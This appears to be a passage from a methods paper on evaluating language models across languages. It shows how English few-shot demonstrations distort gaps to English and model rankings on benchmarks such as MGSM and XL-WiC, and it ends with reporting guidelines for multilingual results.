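Write $a(s,t)$ for a model's accuracy with demonstrations in language $s$ and questions in language $t$. The gap between English and a target language $t$ then has two parts:

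$$\underbrace{a(\text{en},\text{en}) - a(\text{en},t)}_{\text{measured gap}} = \underbrace{a(\text{en},\text{en}) - a(t,t)}_{\text{gap with in-language demonstrations}} + \underbrace{a(t,t) - a(\text{en},t)}_{\text{loss from English demonstrations}}$$

The term $a(t,t)$ cancels on the right, so the equation holds for any scores. It is useful because the two parts need different remedies. A few solved examples in the target language would remove the second part but not the first.

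The MGSM results in *Blessing of Multilinguality* supply all the terms, since every language has the same 250 problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 87.2% of them in English. In the four low-resource languages it did as follows:

| Language | English demonstrations | Native demonstrations | Measured gap to English | Gap with native demonstrations | Loss from English demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
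| Bengali | 52.4 | 67.2 | 34.8 | 20.0 | 14.8 |
| Swahili | 67.2 | 72.4 | 20.0 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Thai | 69.2 | 76.4 | 18.0 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Telugu | 39.6 | 58.0 | 47.6 | 29.2 | 18.4 |

For Bengali, 34.8 = 20.0 + 14.8, so over two-fifths of the apparent gap to English comes from the demonstrations.

With 250 questions per language, the Bengali score of 52.4% has a standard error of 3.2 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 46% to 59%. The loss column compares two prompts on the same questions. Across the four languages, the two prompts disagreed on 252 of 1,000 answers. If that share holds in each language, every loss has a standard error of about 3.1 points. Swahili's loss of 5.2 points could therefore be chance, and Thai's is borderline, but the losses in Bengali and Telugu are too large to be chance. Telugu lost 13.2 points more than Swahili, about three times the standard error of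 that difference (4.4 points), so the loss probably varies between languages.

English demonstrations lower scores more in some languages than in others, which also distorts comparisons among the target languages. Bengali trails Swahili by 14.8 points with English demonstrations and by 5.2 with native ones. The four low-resource languages rank in the same order under both prompts, but Swahili and Spanish switch places. The model scores higher in mathematics in Swahili (67.2%) than in Spanish (63.6%) with English demonstrations, but lower with native ones (72.4% against 81.2%). The low Spanish score with English demonstrations may be specific to that experiment, since Kirtane and Huang got a much higher one.

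The loss can also be zero or negative. This table applies the split to four models, using their average accuracy over the same four low-resource languages:

| Model | Measured gap to English | Gap with native demonstrations | Loss from English demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22.2 | 24.3 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1 | 18.7 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.0 | 34.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.0 | 9.6 | −0.6 |

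For Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o-mini, the gap between languages is almost the same with English demonstrations as with native ones. However, English demonstrations make Llama 3.1's gap look wider than its predecessor's, while native demonstrations show that it is narrower. An evaluator who uses English demonstrations to track whether models are becoming more even across languages could therefore get the direction of change wrong.

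### Rankings that change with the prompt

If English demonstrations cost every model the same, they would lower all the scores and leave the ranking alone. On XL-WiC, the test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they did not. These are average accuracies on its four low-resource languages (Bulgarian, Croatian, Estonian and Persian), from *Blessing of Multilinguality*, with each model's rank in brackets:

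| Model | English demonstrations | Native demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.4 (4) | 71.9 (1) |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4 (3) | 63.1 (2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4 (8) | 62.9 (3) |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 58.8 (1) | 61.7 (4) |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 51.5 (6) | 60.2 (5) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.8 (2) | 58.7 (6) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 53.7 (5) | 58.2 (7) |
| Qwen2 7B | 48.5 (7) | 57.8 (8) |

With English demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B comes last, four points behind Qwen2 7B. Switching to native-language demonstrations moves it to third, five points ahead of Qwen2 7B, and moves GPT-4o-mini from the middle of the table to a clear first place. Even large leads can disappear. Qwen2.5 7B is 13 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B with English demonstrations but four points behind with native ones.

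Answers that the scoring program could not parse probably account for part of this. If so, the first column ranks models partly by whether they replied "Yes" or "No" in English, which is a poor measure of how well they handle Croatian.

Some changes in model rankings are only noise, so a strict rule for calling a ranking reversed is useful. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) tests how well models judge their own answers in different languages. It counts two models as reversed only if the 95% interval for the difference between them excludes zero in both settings and the difference has opposite signs.

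Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 meet this standard on XL-WiC. If the two models' answers to its 1,560 questions are treated as independent, Qwen2 leads by between 0.5 and 7.5 points with English demonstrations, and Llama 3.1 leads by between 1.7 and 8.5 with native ones. On MGSM, 5 of the 28 possible pairs of models change order between English and native demonstrations, but only one of those pairs meets the standard. Llama 3 8B scores 64.2% to Llama 3.1 8B's 57.1% with English demonstrations, but 62.1% to its 68.5% with native ones, so someone deciding whether to upgrade would reach opposite conclusions depending on the prompt. Like McNemar's test, these intervals treat the 1,000 answers as independent, so they are only approximate.

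The language of the instructions can also change how models rank. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) tested nine models on Korean exam questions with English and then Korean prompts. On KMMLU-Redux, DeepSeek R1 beat OpenAI's o4-mini by 78.5% to 75.8% with the English prompt but trailed it by 75.4% to 76.2% with the Korean one. That 0.8-point gap could be chance, and DeepSeek R1 stayed ahead with both prompts on the harder KMMLU-Pro. The effect of switching to Korean on KMMLU-Redux differed between models by much more than 0.8 points. QwQ 32B lost 4.7 points, while three of the nine models gained slightly.

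Averaging over languages also hides changes in how models rank. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a knowledge benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average over 91 languages, but another model beat it in 36 of them. The difference was statistically significant in only eight languages, so many of those 36 results may be due to chance. The rankings for individual languages correlated strongly with the overall one. An average is therefore a good guide to which models are broadly strong, but less reliable for choosing the best model for a particular language.

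### Tables that mix strategies

Many evaluators use target-language demonstrations where a development set exists and English ones elsewhere, which gives the less helpful prompt to the languages with the least data. Suppose MGSM had a development set for Thai but not for Telugu. Llama 3.1 8B would then score 76.4% in Thai and 39.6% in Telugu, a gap of 36.8 points. The gap is 29.6 points if both languages get English demonstrations and 18.4 if each gets demonstrations in its own language. Mixing the prompts doubles the smaller gap, and readers of the table could not tell unless the evaluator marked the change of prompt.

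Published tables tend to mix prompting strategies between datasets, as MEGA's main results do. In neighbouring columns, GPT-4 has an F1 score of 68.3 on XQuAD with English demonstrations and 71.5 on TyDiQA-GoldP with in-language demonstrations. The three-point difference may reflect the prompts, the questions or both. Ahuja and colleagues disclose the switch in the table's caption, but a reader who copies the scores into another table will probably leave the caption out.

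MEGAVERSE also mixes Belebele scores from two sources. Ahuja and colleagues ran most of the models themselves but copied the scores for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo from the paper that introduced the dataset. The two groups worked separately, so their prompts and scoring programs may differ.

They then pool all their experiments into one ranking of language families and another of tasks. Germanic languages score highest, and Bantu and Afro-Asiatic languages lowest. Models do better on multiple-choice reading than on open question answering. The pooled scores combine monolingual prompts, English demonstrations and prompts with no demonstrations. Two of the question-answering datasets were tested with English demonstrations, so some of the difficulty of question answering may come from the prompt, though multiple-choice questions are surely easier.

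A second problem with the pooling is that a language family can rank higher because more datasets include it. To stop thinly tested families from dominating, Ahuja and colleagues multiply each family's average score by its share of all the experiments. Iranian languages average 0.31 over 320 experiments and end up with 0.05, while Basque averages 0.54 over 10 experiments and ends up with 0.003.

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) follow a rule in *M-GATE* that would prevent most of these problems. A panel of three models grades the translations in their benchmark, and they never mix panels within one reported result. If a company withdraws one of the graders, they will rescore all the stored outputs with the new panel, or a sample large enough to estimate the offset between the two panels. An evaluator can apply the same rule to prompts. If one language or dataset forces a switch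 to English demonstrations, the evaluator can also run English demonstrations on the others and put those scores in a separate column.

### When equal prompts are not equal tests

Suppose every language did get demonstrations of the same kind. The questions could still be harder in one language than in another for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's ability. Psychologists have a name for what is missing, *measurement invariance*. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI needs its own tests instead of human ones, gives the standard definition. A score $X$ is invariant if

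$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y),$$

where $F$ is the distribution of scores, $\xi$ is the ability that the test should measure and $g$ is the group, which here means the language. In words, test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of each score whichever group they belong to. Without that property, a difference between two groups' scores may come from the test.

Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, makes it possible to check this question by question. The simplest version gives each test-taker $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each question $j$ a difficulty $b_j$. The probability of a correct answer is

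$$P(X_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the question has an even chance. If the difficulty rises by one unit (a "logit"), its chance falls to about 27%.

A second version multiplies $\theta_i - b_j$ by a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A question that all models get right about half the time has a discrimination near zero and doesn't help an evaluator tell which model is better. A third version adds a guessing parameter, the chance that even a very weak model answers correctly.

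A question shows *differential item functioning* if it is unusually hard or easy in one language after allowing for how hard the test is in that language overall. For example, a translator might render "a dozen eggs" in an English problem as "12 eggs". This removes a step, so the problem becomes easier relative to the others in that language.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for such questions in two benchmarks that translators produced from English. They ran 102 models on MGSM in 11 languages and 103 on Global MMLU, a set of exam questions, in seven. They estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language. To put these estimates on a common scale, they anchored them to the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank changed least between languages. They then tested whether each remaining question was harder or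 easier in translation than in English, correcting for the number of tests.

On MGSM, an average of 48.3% of the tested questions had shifted significantly, ranging from about 34% to 63% by language, with the highest shares in Telugu and Swahili. On Global MMLU, the average was 31.8%, ranging from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. Pooled over both benchmarks, the average shift would change a 50% chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points, or about 38 points for the questions that shifted significantly.

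These percentages leave out the anchors. MGSM has 63 anchors among its 250 problems, so 48.3% of the other 187 is about 90 problems, or 36% of the benchmark. The method also assumes, incorrectly, that all questions discriminate equally well, which could explain some of the apparent shifts. It is also puzzling that the science and mathematics domain of Global MMLU had the largest share of shifted questions (45.1%, compared with 23.5% in the humanities), because science questions kept their order of difficulty across languages better than questions in other subjects did.

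Even so, the main finding seems solid, because the order of difficulty varies a great deal between languages. The rank correlation between the difficulty of MGSM problems in German and in Russian was 0.72, but between French and Telugu it was only 0.19. Discrimination carried over even less, with an average correlation of about 0.10 between languages. Noise in the estimates doesn't fully explain this, because when Dhar and colleagues split the models into two random halves and estimated discrimination in the same language from each, the two sets correlated at 0.61.

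Model rankings changed much less under translation than the difficulty of individual questions did. Dhar and colleagues used difficulty estimates from one language to pick half of the questions, then used those questions to rank models in another language. For models left out of the estimation, this ranking typically correlated with the ranking on all the questions at 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. Because their models vary widely in ability, the correlation could be high even if neighbouring models swapped places. None of the models had more than 20 billion parameters, and shifts could differ for the strongest systems.

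Some of the questions probably shifted because of translation errors, which can be fixed. Peter and colleagues found that after they corrected MGSM's faulty items and the scoring of its answers, the gap to English became much smaller and disappeared for some languages, especially with large models. Better demonstrations would not have produced this improvement, and the loss from using English demonstrations remains after the questions are corrected.

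A more basic problem with IndicQA is that it is not parallel, so a Hindi item has no English version to compare it with. Burkert and colleagues have the same problem in part of M-GATE, where linguists wrote 100 especially hard grammar items for each of 30 languages. They advise comparing models within one language, or following one language over successive model releases, and they reject claims that one language is twice as hard as another. This advice also applies to IndicQA, because if GPT-4 scores higher in Hindi than in Odia, the Hindi questions may just be easier.

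### Whether native demonstrations are a fairer standard

Splitting the gap this way treats native-language demonstrations as the reference, but one could object that they are no more neutral than English ones. Languages with little data are likely to get the worst-written examples. Where the benchmark is not parallel, the examples also differ in content, so some languages may get more helpful ones by chance. On this view, English demonstrations can at least be kept the same for every language.

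The quality of the examples seems to matter little for tests with short, fixed answers, where even machine-translated examples did almost as well as native ones in *Blessing of Multilinguality*. It may matter much more on IndicQA.

The objection goes beyond quality, because a model that reads Telugu poorly may learn less from Telugu examples than from English ones. Llama 3 8B solved 60.0% of the Telugu problems with English demonstrations and 54.8% with Telugu ones, although a difference of that size could be chance. Since the "native" prompts kept some English text, the first part of the split is the gap under one particular mixed prompt, not the model's true gap in ability.

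An evaluator could instead look for a prompt that is equally foreign to English and to the target languages, which would need no target-language data. Japanese demonstrations come close to this for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on English questions barely drops (86.0%), and the gaps to English are 19.6 points for Bengali, 13.2 for Swahili, 10.8 for Thai and 28.0 for Telugu, all within 1.6 points of the gaps with native demonstrations.

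The benefit of a Japanese pivot does not carry over to other models. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the gap between English and Bengali is 46.4 points with English demonstrations, 28.8 with native ones and 57.6 with Japanese ones. Nobody could have predicted that a Japanese pivot would help one model and hurt the other. Leaving out the demonstrations for every language, English included, also treats them all the same, but it penalises models that need to see the answer format.

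No prompt is neutral, so a comparison is more trustworthy if its direction is the same under two prompts with different biases. If Bengali trails English by 20 points with one prompt and 35 with the other, the evaluator can claim a gap of at least 20 points under both prompts, but should not report the gap as a single number.

### Which comparisons hold

The table assumes that the evaluator has used the same English demonstrations, template and scoring program throughout.

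| Comparison | What English demonstrations alone support | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, same questions, one language | Which model does better with this prompt | A second prompting condition, if the claim is about the language in general |
| Successive versions of one model, one language | Whether the score with this prompt went up | A second condition, since the loss can change between versions |
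| A target language and English, parallel questions | The gap a user with only English examples would see | A second condition, to separate out the loss, and a check of the translations |
| Two target languages, parallel questions | Very large gaps only | A second condition and a check of the translations |
| Two languages, separately written questions | Nothing about which language the model knows better | A parallel benchmark |
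| Two datasets with different strategies | Nothing reliable | The same strategy on both |
| A new score and a published one | Nothing reliable if the prompts differ | A fresh run of the older model with the new prompt |

The second condition will usually use native demonstrations from one of the substitutes for a development set, and it can be run on a subset of the questions. If two prompts disagree on a quarter of the answers, as they did for Llama 3.1 8B, the sample-size formula for paired comparisons gives about 200 questions to detect a 10-point loss and about 800 to detect a 5-point loss. For IndicQA, 200 questions in each of eleven languages add 2,200 prompts per model, compared with 18,579 for the full test.

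The strongest models will often show no loss in the second condition, and the evaluator can then compare the English-demonstration scores with more confidence.

### What to report

A reader who wants to reuse a score needs to know how the evaluator obtained it. A results table and a page of notes can cover the following:

1. The languages of the instruction, the demonstrations, the test questions and any reasoning, listed separately. "Zero-shot" alone is not enough.
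2. The number of demonstrations, where they came from, and whether every language had the same ones. If any came from the test set, give the number of questions left.
3. The full text of the prompt, any other templates tried, and how the evaluator chose between them.
4. The exact model version, the date of the run, and the temperature and output limit.
5. A score for each language, with the number of questions and a 95% interval. An average over languages can go next to these scores but should not replace them.
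6. The English score, if there is one, with a note that it comes from monolingual prompting.
7. The scores from a second prompting condition, on a stated sample, and the difference for each language and model.
8. A visible mark on any score that used a different strategy or came from someone else's paper. Such scores should stay out of averages and rankings.
9. Whether the questions are parallel, who wrote or translated them, and whether native speakers checked them.
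10. For claims that one model beats another, a paired test on the same questions, and a list of the pairs that change order between the two prompting conditions.
11. The shares of refusals, wrong-language answers and unreadable answers.
12. If a language model graded the answers, its name, its prompt and the language of that prompt.

The last item needs extra care when scores are close. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) reports that 10–14% of judges' verdicts flipped when the language of the material changed, which is enough to reorder similar models. It recommends swapping the order of the answers, checking that a translated answer gets the same verdict as the original, adding pairs that mean the same thing and should tie, auditing the translations, and reporting intervals or paired tests for each subset.

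Most of this fits in a short entry. For the Bengali example, it could read: "We tested Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0 on the 250 Bengali problems in MGSM, which native speakers translated from English. The instruction and worked solutions were in English. The model solved 52.4% of the problems (95% interval 46–59) with six English demonstrations and 67.2% (61–73) with six Bengali demonstrations. It solved 87.2% (83–91) of the English problems with six English demonstrations."
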